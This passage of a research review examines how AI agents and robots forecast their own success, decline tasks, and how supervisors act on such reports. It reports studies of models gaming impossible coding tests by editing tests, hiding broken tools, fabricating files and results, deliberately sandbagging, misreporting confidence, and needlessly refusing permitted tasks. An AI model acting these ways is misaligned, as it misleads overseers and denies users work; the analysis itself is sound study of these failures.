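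In the 100-task example with G = L = 1, the agent's inflated forecasts lead it to accept every task and expect a total of 60, but it finishes with 0. With corrected forecasts of 80% and 20%, it would earn 30, even though the ranking of the tasks is the same. An agent that has to decide how many tasks to accept therefore needs accurate probabilities as well as an accurate ranking.

### Contracts that cost money to fail

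Barkan and colleagues also tested language models on this kind of decision, offering each model a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model estimated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined. It wrote the program and was told whether the program passed only if it had accepted.

The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They ran 512 trials per model, one for every possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the contracts were solvable. A model that accepted all or none of the contracts would make no profit on average. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

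GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and by the fifth contract was accepting about half. Its profits rose, as did those of the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, despite being larger.

The successful models had barely improved at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, and Sonnet 3.5 had not improved at all. They made money by accepting fewer contracts. The average profit per contract is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks a model accepts and the share of unsolvable tasks it accepts. A model that accepts everything therefore averages zero profit, however well it ranks the tasks. Sonnet 3.5 already ranked tasks well enough to profit once it became selective.

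Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices fitted their stated chances of success. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and these thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. The choices were therefore roughly rational given the forecasts, and the poor results came mostly from forecasts that were too high. The models also declined some contracts that were worth taking by their own forecasts, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its forecasts did. This could reflect risk aversion, or the model could have learned to discount its own inflated forecasts, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

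The setting made good decisions easier in some ways. The prompt told models that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence, so they didn't have to work that out. Each model gave its forecast and its decision in the same line, which encourages consistency between them. And because every task could be done by either all the models or none, a general sense of difficulty was enough to decide well. An agent choosing among real bugs, however, would face many tasks with a middling chance of success.

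### Reasons for declining

All the contracts were permitted and fully specified, so lack of ability was the only good reason to decline. In ordinary use, an agent may also lack a tool or a fact, or the task may break a rule. A supervisor needs to know which reason applies because the remedies differ. A task that is too hard for one agent can go to a stronger one, but a stronger agent should also refuse a forbidden task. If a tool is missing or an instruction is ambiguous, someone can supply the tool or explain the instruction.

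Rule-based refusals can look like incompetence in test results. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when its refusals counted as failures. The lower score is useful to someone who needs answers from that model, but it doesn't mean the model couldn't answer the questions it refused.

In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write 450 tasks it thought it could do and 450 it thought it couldn't. After removing malformed tasks, they gave each model 400 of each kind to attempt, with the option of declining and giving a reason. A model's choice to attempt or decline a task matched its original judgment at most 80% of the time.

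Kale and Nadadur compared two opinions from the same model without checking whether its answers were correct. They also counted it as a disagreement when the model declined a task both times but for different reasons. Their conclusion that models misjudge their capabilities at least 20% of the time therefore goes beyond what they measured.

All five models declined, on ethical grounds, some tasks that they had themselves written as acceptable, which is a sign of needless refusal. When a model changed its reason for declining, it often confused missing information with a lack of skill. This mistake made up half of GPT-4o's confusions between types of reason. A supervisor who believed such a refusal might look for a stronger agent when the task only needed another sentence of instructions. These models date from 2024, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones.

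### Impossible tasks and missing tools

To measure whether agents stop when they should, researchers build tasks that no agent can complete honestly. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, started with tasks that three strong models had completed using a fixed set of tools. They then removed the tools that all the successful runs had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed that about 95% of a sample were impossible. The instructions required each model to judge before starting whether the task was feasible and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't.

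GPT-5.5 wrongly carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%, with the other seven models in between. Carrying on used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping. The models failed to stop most often on simulated customer-service tasks with long chains of steps, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on 99% of the time.

Splitting the work between two models greatly reduced how often they wrongly continued. When Qwen3.5-122B planned the task and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out, they wrongly continued on 2.6% of tasks, compared with 57.8% for Qwen3.5-122B alone. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because a planner has to list the required tools before any are used, which reveals whether any are missing. Changing the planner affected the results much more than changing the model that carried out the task.

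Cheng and colleagues also report that models completed many of the impossible tasks correctly, perhaps from memory. But their count for each model matches the number of tasks on which that model carried on, so the counts probably measure how often models continued rather than how often they succeeded.

An agent that continues despite a problem may also hide it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with faults such as a broken file reader or a document that didn't exist. The agents failed to report the broken file reader in 62.5% of cases on average, from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When they had to download a document that didn't exist, they made up a file and passed it off as the real one in 45% of cases. GPT-5 never did so on those tasks, though it failed to report the broken file reader in 62.5% of cases.

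Newer models appear to be more honest about missing tools. Claude Mythos Preview scored 84.8% on tests of this, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier Claude model, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of a document that Anthropic released with the model.

Coding benchmarks can detect false success automatically. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. Models were told to follow the instructions, so a model could pass the tests only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or by recognizing a test input and returning the expected answer. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of software tasks with one altered test value and on 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other.

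*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran a simpler set of such tasks with current models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. The tasks differ, so these rates don't show how much models have improved since GPT-5. In 16 of the 55 cases of cheating, the agent wrote the trick into its first version of the program, before running any test, when it could have reported the contradiction instead.

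How a task is set up strongly affects these rates. The table gives the share of impossible tasks on which an agent cheated or concealed a failure, before and after a change to its instructions.

| Source | Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Option to stop and flag the task for a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Same | o3 | 49% | 12% |
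| Guo and colleagues | Instruction not to guess and to report problems | Kimi-k2 | 83% | 50% |
| Guo and colleagues | Same | GLM-4.5 | 78% | 30% |
| Ghosh | Instruction not to write code for specific tests | Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 2% |

The option to flag a task did little for Claude Opus 4.1. It helped the OpenAI models and only slightly reduced their performance on ordinary tasks. Some common instructions have the opposite effect. Guo and colleagues found that agents concealed more failures when they had to answer in a fixed format, such as a choice among several options. If the format has no place to report that a file would not open, an agent is more likely to make up an answer. Dropping the format requirement reduced GLM-4.5's concealment rate from 87.5% to 52.5%.

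Agents also reveal some information only when asked directly. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed the trick in all 55 cases. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cases.

The rates above come from tasks designed to be impossible, unlike most real tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that in about 0.25% of OpenAI employees' own coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results. OpenAI attributes this partly to overeagerness to complete the task.

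Before an agent starts a coding task, a separate program can check whether the task's description and tests contradict each other. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes one that translates both into formal logic and tries to prove that no program could satisfy them. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it missed 8.1% of contradictions, while a language model that read the task and gave a verdict missed 39.8%. It produced a machine-checked proof for 67% of contradictions when it also had the unaltered tests for comparison, which a manager with a new bug would not have. This kind of check can detect only tasks that no agent could complete, so it would miss a possible task that is too hard for a particular agent.

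### Asking for what is missing

Many tasks become possible once someone answers a question. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 database and software tasks. One database task, for example, was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the removed or obscured information. The table shows how often each model completed a task within three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask.

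| Model | Database tasks: informed / had to ask | Software tasks: informed / had to ask | Gaps resolved: database / software | Relevant questions: database / software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 5% | 67% / 2% | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 17% | 67% / 1% | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 35% | 85% / 5% | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 39% | 69% / 9% | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% |

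The completion rates somewhat overstate the problem, because the researchers chose tasks that an agent can pass only by resolving every gap, so one that resolves three out of four still fails. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure, and no model resolved as many as 40% of the gaps in software tasks.

In one class of failures, Claude's work departed from what the user wanted. In 45% of these failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway.

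When Claude Opus 4.6 could read only the description of a database task and not the database itself, the share of information gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps became noticeable only once the agent had explored the database. An agent that must accept or decline based on the description alone will therefore accept many tasks that it later can't finish without help. A manager could let it inspect the files before asking for a forecast, as Kaddour and colleagues did in their coding experiment.

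Questions also take up someone's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which several agents rely on one person to answer their questions. Each agent can search the records for the missing fact, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask. Once an agent has finished the independent work, whether it should keep searching or ask depends on how many searches have failed. More independent work can make it better to ask sooner, presumably because the agent can do that work while it waits for an answer. However, asking sooner increases the demand on the person.

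### Training agents to hold back

The threshold formula helps explain why agents rarely decline. Suppose training gives 1 point for a completed task and 0 for either a failure or a refusal. Then L and the threshold are both 0, and an agent should attempt every task it has any chance of completing. Most coding benchmarks also score agents this way.

Penalizing failure or rewarding refusal raises the threshold, but too large a reward leads to needless refusals. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1, and a refusal earns a. The threshold becomes (1 + a) / 2. In the 100-task example with corrected forecasts, the agent accepts the easy tasks as long as a is below 0.6. Above 0.6, it declines all 100 tasks, which avoids any failures but also gives up 40 successes. A user who gets nothing from a refusal then ends with 0 points instead of 30.

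Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap in the task, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it found. Leaving out the final reward, asking a question raised the expected score if the question had more than a 25% chance of being relevant (0.1 / 0.4). After training on 120 tasks, the model found more gaps, asked a higher proportion of relevant questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The tests used only 30 new tasks in each area, and all of them contained gaps, so they can't show how often the trained model would interrupt someone with questions about a clear task.

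Tests made up entirely of impossible tasks have the same weakness, because an agent that always stopped would get a perfect score. Suppose a planner misses 2.6% of impossible tasks, like the best pair in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, but also stops on 10% of possible ones, a figure invented for illustration. If 50 tasks in 1,000 are impossible, it correctly stops on about 49 of them and needlessly stops on 95 possible ones. About two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes, so even a low rate of needless refusals matters when impossible tasks are rare.

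The single-model results suggest there may be a trade-off. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B were the best at stopping on impossible tasks, but they completed only about 50% of the original, possible ones, compared with 57% to 60% for the other seven models. Needless stops may account for some of this gap, though these two models may also have been worse at using the tools.

### Why a refusal doesn't prove inability

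An agent's stated chance of success can also depend on how the statement affects its reward. Suppose a manager assigns a bug only to agents that claim at least a 75% chance of fixing it, and training has given an agent one point for each bug it fixes, with no penalty for failures. If its true chance is 60%, it gets no points by reporting that figure but an average of 0.6 points by claiming 90%. An agent that training has penalized for failures but not for refusals has the opposite incentive and can reduce its risk of a penalty by understating its chances. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score removes both incentives only if the agent's reward depends solely on the forecast's accuracy.

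Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's reported confidence may differ from whatever guides its decisions. In their experiment the two matched closely, which is some evidence that the reports were sincere. But the models were paid only for the programs they wrote, so they had nothing to gain by misreporting their confidence. The result doesn't show that reports would stay sincere if reported confidence determined who got the work.

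Barkan and colleagues also discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Overconfidence makes it harder for the model to hit a chosen score. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems, believes it can solve those and 20 others, and wants to score 40. If it picks 40 of those 80 at random to try properly and fails the rest on purpose, it will score about 30. They expect that such undershooting would often be noticeable. Better self-knowledge would make agents more useful to an honest manager, but it would also let a sandbagging model hit its target.

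Incentives can change an agent's behaviour without changing its ability. When Ghosh added the sentence "This session is recorded" to the instructions, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 6 of 60 impossible tasks instead of 22, and its results on the solvable versions didn't measurably change. The experiment tested cheating rather than forecasting, but it shows that one sentence about consequences can change what an agent does when it can't succeed honestly.

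A manager can test refusals by having the agent attempt a random sample of the tasks it declined, in a copy of the code where failure does no harm. Any successes would show that the agent had declined work it could do. Failures would be weaker evidence that it couldn't do the work, because an agent with a reason to appear incapable could also fail on purpose.

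## What supervisors do when a robot reports its chances

The University of Colorado group behind FaMSeC ran two online experiments to test whether people make better decisions when a robot reports its chances of success. Both measured trust by questionnaire and team performance by task outcomes. The second also measured reliance during the task by tracking whether the person or the robot was driving.

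### Approving or cancelling a delivery

The larger experiment comes from Israelsen's 2019 dissertation. As Israelsen and colleagues describe it, 255 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, played the dispatcher. Each person decided whether to approve or cancel 40 runs, and for each run they saw a map with the truck, the gang and the destination. Some people received the truck's outcome assessment, some its solver quality, some both and some neither. The reports were grades in words, not numbers.

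Participants earned money for approved runs that arrived. They lost a lot for approving a run that ended in capture and a little for cancelling. The paper gives no amounts, but the small penalty for cancelling matters because it makes riskier runs worth approving. Suppose an arrival gains 1 point, a capture loses 3 and a cancellation loses 0.5. Approving is then better on average when the chance of success p satisfies

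p − 3(1 − p) > −0.5

which means p > 62.5%. If cancelling cost nothing, the threshold would be 75%.

The group with both reports did significantly better than the other groups and completed more deliveries on average. In their shorter 2022 account, Israelsen and Ahmed say that either report, or both, had a strong positive effect on the total score, a weaker positive effect on trust, and almost no effect on how long people took to decide. Neither account gives the average scores, so it is hard to judge how much a real dispatcher would gain.

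It is surprising that the solver report would help, because outcome assessment simulates the truck's own policy and so already reflects any weakness in the planning. These dispatchers also could not ask for a better planner. One possible explanation is that the grades in words discarded detail. Two maps with the same outcome grade may have had quite different chances of success, and the solver grade may have helped people tell them apart. People with two reports may also have paid more attention. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one group a second report with no useful information.

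Neither account gives separate counts for good and bad runs, so the higher number of completed deliveries could mean that people became more selective or just approved more runs of every kind.

Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a good sign. They think people's expectations matched what they had seen the truck do on a difficult task, and that the mere presence of a report did not inflate their trust. A small average change can't establish this. The truck was equally able in every group, so well-informed people should have trusted it much more than people without reports if the latter trusted it far too little, and less if the latter trusted it too much. To test the interpretation, researchers would have to ask each person how often they expected the truck to succeed and compare the answer with how often it did.

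### Taking over the driving

In the second experiment, Conlon and colleagues let supervisors do more than approve or cancel the task. Their 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a grid 31 squares long and 8 high. They could see only the obstacles near the robot and the areas it had already explored. They could switch between manual and automatic driving at any time, or abort the task. The task failed if the robot entered a crater. Debris could push the robot onto a neighbouring square, but only under automatic driving.

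Supervisors started each task with 5 points, which counted towards a cash bonus. They lost all 5 if the task failed, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Letting the robot drive all the way left them with an average of 5 points times its chance of success. Aborting at once left 2 points, so using the robot was better if its chance of success was above 40%. Driving 20 moves by hand without a mistake left 3 points, which was better than automatic driving unless the robot's chance was above 60%. Driving 30 moves by hand without a mistake left 2 points, the same as aborting at once.

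The 1,237 recorded tasks average about eight per person, four with a report and four without. Each report was one of the five grades from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants got informed reports, which the robot computed with FaMSeC's outcome assessment, and others got random ones. Each participant also had either a good driver, which followed the best available policy, or a poor one, which chose its direction at random half the time. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of report or driver they had.

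| Comparison | What it concerns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good driver against poor driver | Team performance | Fewer failures with the good driver |
| Informed reports against no reports | Team performance | Fewer failures |
| Good driver against poor driver | Trust | Much higher with the good driver |
| Informed reports against no reports | Trust | Slightly higher, but not significantly (p = 0.06 for capability, 0.25 for reliability) |
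| High grades against low grades | Reliance | More automatic driving after high grades |

### Fewer failures, but more aborts

Conlon and colleagues conclude that informed reports improved outcomes. Their test shows that the mix of successes, failures and aborts changed. It doesn't show that more robots reached the goal, because aborts rose when people had reports. Aborting a run that would have failed saves 2 points, while aborting one that would have succeeded loses 3. If the alternative is to let the robot drive, extra aborts therefore raise the score only when more than 60% of those runs would have failed. The paper doesn't compare the points people earned with and without reports, so it doesn't show whether the change in outcomes raised their scores.

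More seriously, the test also left out the random reports, though Conlon and colleagues show the outcomes for them in a chart. People with informed reports had both accurate information and an on-screen message about the robot's confidence, while people with no reports had neither. Any such message, even a meaningless one, might make people more careful. Comparing informed with random reports would have kept the message and changed only its accuracy. Without that comparison, the result can't be credited to accuracy alone.

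They suggest that aborts rose because a report gives people an idea of how hard the task is. That explanation works for informed reports, but a random grade is unrelated to difficulty. If aborts rose just as much with random reports, some people abandoned tasks because of false information.

The effect is also smaller than the paper states. Cramér's V measures how strongly two classifications are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). When one of them has only two categories, as here, it is

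V = √(χ² / N)

where χ² is the test statistic and N the number of observations. The paper gives χ² = 19.8 and N = 904, so V is 0.15. The printed value is 0.22, which the paper describes as moderate. By a common rule of thumb, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is moderate. The same formula gives 0.36 for the comparison between good and poor drivers, close to the printed 0.35.

The test also seems to treat every task as independent, although each person did several. A cautious person who aborts one task will probably abort others, so four tasks by one person provide less evidence than four tasks by four people. A rough correction divides χ² by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per person in each condition and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 4 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, χ² drops from 19.8 to 12.4 and the p-value is about 0.002. In the extreme case where each person's four tasks always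 end the same way, the p-value rises above 0.05, to about 0.08. The change in outcomes is therefore probably real, though modest.

The accuracy of the informed reports is less clear. Conlon and colleagues computed the grades by simulating the good driver's policy on each map, and they mention no separate simulations for the poor driver. The poor driver picks its direction at random half the time, so it is much more likely to end up in a crater. If its grades came from the good driver's simulations, many of the "informed" participants received overconfident reports, and the experiment would understate how much an accurate report can help.

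### Following a report that means nothing

To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues used what they call control proportion:

Control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

The measure is 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the person does. If the robot makes 15 moves and the person makes 5, it is 0.5. Conlon and colleagues present it as an objective measure of trust, but it is based on behaviour, so in this report's terms it measures reliance.

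People drove more by hand after "bad" and "very bad" grades than after "good" and "very good" ones. This was true both for informed reports alone and when the researchers pooled them with random reports. The researchers observed that people tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate.

The pooled analysis doesn't test random reports separately, but its figures fit that observation. A calculation from the published statistics puts the grade's share of the variation in control proportion at roughly 24% with informed reports alone and about 26% with random ones included. More than half of the pooled reports were random, so if people had ignored them, including them would have cut that share by about half.

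Participants had good reason to follow the grades. They had no warning that a grade might be random, most of the map was dark, and four tasks gave them little chance to discover this. A dispatcher who worked with the same truck for months might learn to ignore its reports if they were useless, much as people in the memory experiment that Robohub described adjusted their trust with experience. But her early decisions would still depend on the truck's grades. An overconfident report could lead a new dispatcher to send the truck into an ambush that she might have avoided without a report.

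Participants still used automatic driving after poor grades, though much less. Conlon and colleagues say this may reflect a bias towards automation. A simpler explanation is that participants lost points for every move they made by hand, and a robot that is unlikely to succeed overall can still cross open ground safely. A sensible supervisor would let it do so and take over near the craters.

Control proportion can't show whether people did this. It counts how many moves each side made but not where, so someone who took over at the edge of a crater gets the same value as someone who took over on open ground. It also depends on how well the robot drives. Suppose a person makes 10 moves by hand and a robot that drives well makes the other 20, giving a control proportion of 0.33. If the robot drives poorly and needs 40 moves for the same stretch, the value rises to 0.6, although the person has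 done just as much. A better measure would record, for each dangerous stretch, who was driving and whether the robot would have got through alone.

### Trust depended more on the driving

Driving quality had a large effect on trust. People with the good driver rated the robot about one standard deviation higher for both reliability and capability than people with the poor driver did. Ratings from people who got informed reports and people who got no reports differed by only about 0.05 standard deviations for reliability and 0.11 for capability, recalculated from the published statistics.

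Even the p-values of 0.25 and 0.06 probably make the evidence for a rise in trust look stronger than it is. Participants filled in the questionnaire once after each set of four tasks, for a total of about 310 questionnaires. But the statistics for the comparison between drivers imply well over 1,000 answers, as if the researchers had counted each questionnaire once for every task in the set. Counting every answer four times doubles the test statistic. Halving it to correct for this raises the p-value from 0.25 to about 0.37 for reliability and from 0.06 to about 0.22 for capability.

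The experiment doesn't prove that reports leave trust unchanged either. With a more realistic count of answers, the difference in capability ratings could plausibly range from a fall of 0.2 standard deviations to a rise of 0.4. That rules out an effect as large as the driver's, but not a modest one. Many participants answered the questionnaire both with and without informed reports, but the researchers treated the two sets of answers as if they came from different people. Comparing each person's two answers would have made the test more sensitive.

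Conlon and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire was partly to blame, and they may be right. They used only the part of the Multidimensional Measure of Trust that concerns performance. The full questionnaire uses a broader definition of trust, set out in HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), that includes honesty and integrity as well as ability and reliability. A robot that correctly warns that it will probably fail may seem more honest without seeming more capable, and the performance questions would not measure that. The warning could even justifiably lower a person's rating of the robot's capability.

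The two published accounts of the experiment describe the trust result differently. The symposium paper, which contains the tests above, mentions small improvements. The abstract of the conference paper, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), lists increased trust as a result without qualification, but the symposium paper's tests don't support an unqualified claim.

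It makes sense that reliance changed while trust hardly did. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) measured the two separately in an online experiment with 400 recruits, who chose whether to let a simulated drone do a task by itself. After seeing the result, they rated its competence and their overall trust in it. People who thought the drone capable and well-intentioned reported more trust, but overall trust alone was not enough to predict who would delegate a given task. A supervisor can hold a steady opinion of a robot and still keep it away from a particular field of craters. A report about one task should help with that kind of decision.

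### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

The conference and symposium papers count as one piece of evidence because the project's page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both under the same 155-person study. No other group seems to have repeated either Colorado experiment.

The closest independent test comes from HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, and used an image classifier rather than a robot. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) kept the requests for help and varied the quality of the self-assessment behind them. The Colorado outcome analysis lacked this comparison.

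Each participant worked with two classifiers, both 80% accurate, on 50 images each. For every image, the classifier first indicated whether it needed help. The person had five seconds to decide whether to step in and type a label, and then saw the classifier's label and confidence. One classifier based its requests on the probability it gave to its chosen label, which is a poor guide to whether the label is right. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. The team scored 100 points for an image if the person stepped in when the classifier was wrong or stayed out when it was right, and nothing otherwise.

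An accuracy of 80% means that each classifier got about 10 of its 50 images wrong and 40 right. In the first round, with eight participants, the averages were:

| Measure | Trained self-assessment | Label probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that people let through (of about 10) | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Correct labels that people needlessly took over (of about 40) | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Team accuracy | 95% | 90% |

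This is better evidence of appropriate reliance than either Colorado experiment provides, because both kinds of mistake fell by about half. The gain in accuracy came entirely from letting through fewer errors (the first row). Letting through 2.4 errors in 50 gives 95% accuracy, and letting through 4.8 gives 90%, so people must have been almost always right when they typed a label themselves. The needless takeovers took effort and lost people points, but they hardly reduced accuracy.

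Trust also rose, by about 34% in the first round and 52% in a second round with eight more people. This effect was much larger than in the driving experiment, perhaps because the two experiments were designed differently. Participants here rated their trust after every image, just after seeing the classifier's label next to its confidence, so they had 50 chances to notice whether low confidence went with wrong labels. The drivers saw only four reports each, with no on-screen prompt to check the grade against the result.

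Warmsley and colleagues modelled their experiment on one by Ingram and colleagues (2021), in which showing people a classifier's confidence did not increase their trust. Trust depended mainly on how accurate the classifier was. Warmsley and colleagues think confidence had no effect because Ingram's group displayed the label probability. Their own comparison supports this, since the two classifiers differed only in the source of their confidence. However, their classifiers also made explicit requests for help, which may affect people more than a number does.

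The rule for requesting help also adapted to the person. In the first round, the system requested help whenever the classifier's confidence was below a threshold that started at 50%. The threshold fell by five points each time the person ignored a request and rose by five each time the person stepped in unasked. In the second round, a small neural network determined when to request help, using the classifier's confidence and a prediction of how much the person trusted it. The requests adapted in the same way for both classifiers, so adaptation doesn't explain the difference between them, but the experiment can't show whether good self-assessment would help as much without adaptation.

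Warmsley and colleagues describe an adaptive system by Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) that displays a machine's confidence only when doing so is likely to improve the person's decision. The system needed fewer displays and still kept people from relying on the machine too much or too little. This could suit a dispatcher who has too many trucks to read a report on each one.

The HRL experiment is limited in what it can show about robots. All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at the company, with experience of AI, and the researchers have applied for a patent on the system. The images were clear pictures of everyday things such as cats and ships, so the person nearly always knew the right answer and only had to guess whether the classifier was right. A dispatcher, by contrast, can't see in advance whether the truck will get through. The classifier's confidence also concerned a single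 finished answer rather than a task still to be done.

### Physical robots

None of these participants supervised a physical robot. Israelsen and colleagues write that a study with real hardware reached similar findings, but in the paper they cite, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, the first author acted as the supervisor, so the study gives no evidence about how other people respond to the reports. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, a more recent paper from the same line of research, argues that such reports would help operators make informed decisions, but its results concern how much computation the reports require and whether they reflect changes in the aircraft's abilities.

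*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* could fill this gap. In this experiment, 21 people worked with a live ground robot that explored an area while they did other tasks. The robot predicted its competence before it set off and updated the prediction along the way. The project's page gives no results.

Reports could be more valuable to a supervisor with other work than they were in the online experiments, where people only had to watch the robot. She can use low grades to decide which robot to watch. But wrong reports are also more dangerous for her, because she may not be watching when a robot with a high grade gets into trouble. They are also more likely with real robots. In the online experiments, the software that simulated the robot also determined what happened to it, so an informed report for the good driver was unlikely to be far off. A real robot's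 simulator may leave out a rough patch or a box in the robot's path, and the driving experiment suggests that people would follow the resulting grade anyway.

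## What users do when an AI model reports its confidence or limits

People in the driving experiment tended to act on a robot's report whether or not it was accurate. An engineering manager might treat a coding agent's forecast the same way, but there appears to be no published experiment in which people see a language-model agent's predicted chance of success, decide whether to give it a real task, and then get the result. Most experiments with AI models instead show people a confidence figure next to a finished answer. People can compare that answer with what they already know, whereas the manager has no work to inspect yet.

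### Delegating before there is an answer

The closest experiment is in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026), in which 800 people acted as managers and assigned projects to either a human worker or an AI system. For each project, they saw the expected accuracy of both and how much the human would enjoy the work, on a scale up to 100. In the first study, with 200 people, it took about 35 points of enjoyment to outweigh a 10-point advantage in accuracy. In the second, with the other 600, it took about 30 points when the stakes were low and 61 when they were high.

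People therefore use a stated accuracy when they delegate, and they give it more weight when the stakes are higher. But the projects were hypothetical and the accuracy figures were part of the scenario, so participants had no reason to doubt them. The studies can't show how people would treat a forecast from the agent itself, or what they would do after it failed a task it had said it would probably complete.

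Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models. When the stakes were high, 11 of them weighed accuracy so heavily that enjoyment would almost never have changed their choice. A model that assigned work this way would be especially vulnerable to inflated forecasts.

Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes showing users two figures before they delegate a task. The first is how often people preferred the model's answer to another model's on similar requests. The second is how often such comparisons ended in a tie, which Gu treats as a sign of risk. Gu tested whether the type of request helped predict winners and difficulty, but not whether the figures helped users. Neither figure measures how likely the model is to complete the task. A model can win most of its comparisons on a type of task it usually fails if its rivals do worse, and a tie may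 mean that both answers were good.

Other studies examine how people delegate to agents that don't forecast whether they will succeed. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks and could first inspect its plans, three of which were correct and three flawed. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) records when people perform an operation themselves and when they hand it to an agent. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) examines what makes 20 students prefer manual control over an agent that can send emails and run commands, and *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveys how much of various tasks people would want an AI to do. These studies can show which tasks people are willing to delegate, but a forecast is useful only if it helps people delegate the right ones.

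### A model that reports where it tends to fail

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of self-assessment that could in principle work before a task. Its 272 participants judged whether people in California earned more or less than $80,000, based on details such as age, education and working hours. Most had help from an AI model that was right 80% of the time.

To assess the model, the researchers trained a decision tree on its past mistakes. The tree sorts people with similar details into groups, and the display showed the model's accuracy for the relevant group. This figure comes from the model's past results on similar cases, so a program could compute it before the model made any prediction, but participants in the experiment saw the two together. The tree itself was only 66% accurate.

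To earn a bonus, each participant classified 40 people and learned after each one whether the decision was correct. The model was wrong about eight of them. The researchers chose these eight so that the model's displayed confidence was suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds of following the model when it was right | When it was wrong and the figure was low | When it was wrong and the figure was high |
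|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

The odds are converted from the published statistics and are relative to people who saw only the prediction. Stating the model's overall accuracy seems to have made people rely on it more, whether it was right or wrong, with almost no gain in performance. Showing a confidence figure for each case made people follow the model more when it was right and less when it was wrong and the figure was low, so most of the change in reliance was for the better. But people were also more likely to follow the model when it was wrong and the figure was high.

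The benefit was small. An average of 82.5% is 33 correct decisions out of 40, one more than a person would have made by always following the model. Behzad and colleagues compared each group with people who had no AI, which doesn't isolate the effect of the display. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores suggests that the confidence group's lead over people who saw only the prediction was barely statistically significant, and that the self-assessment group's lead could be due to chance.

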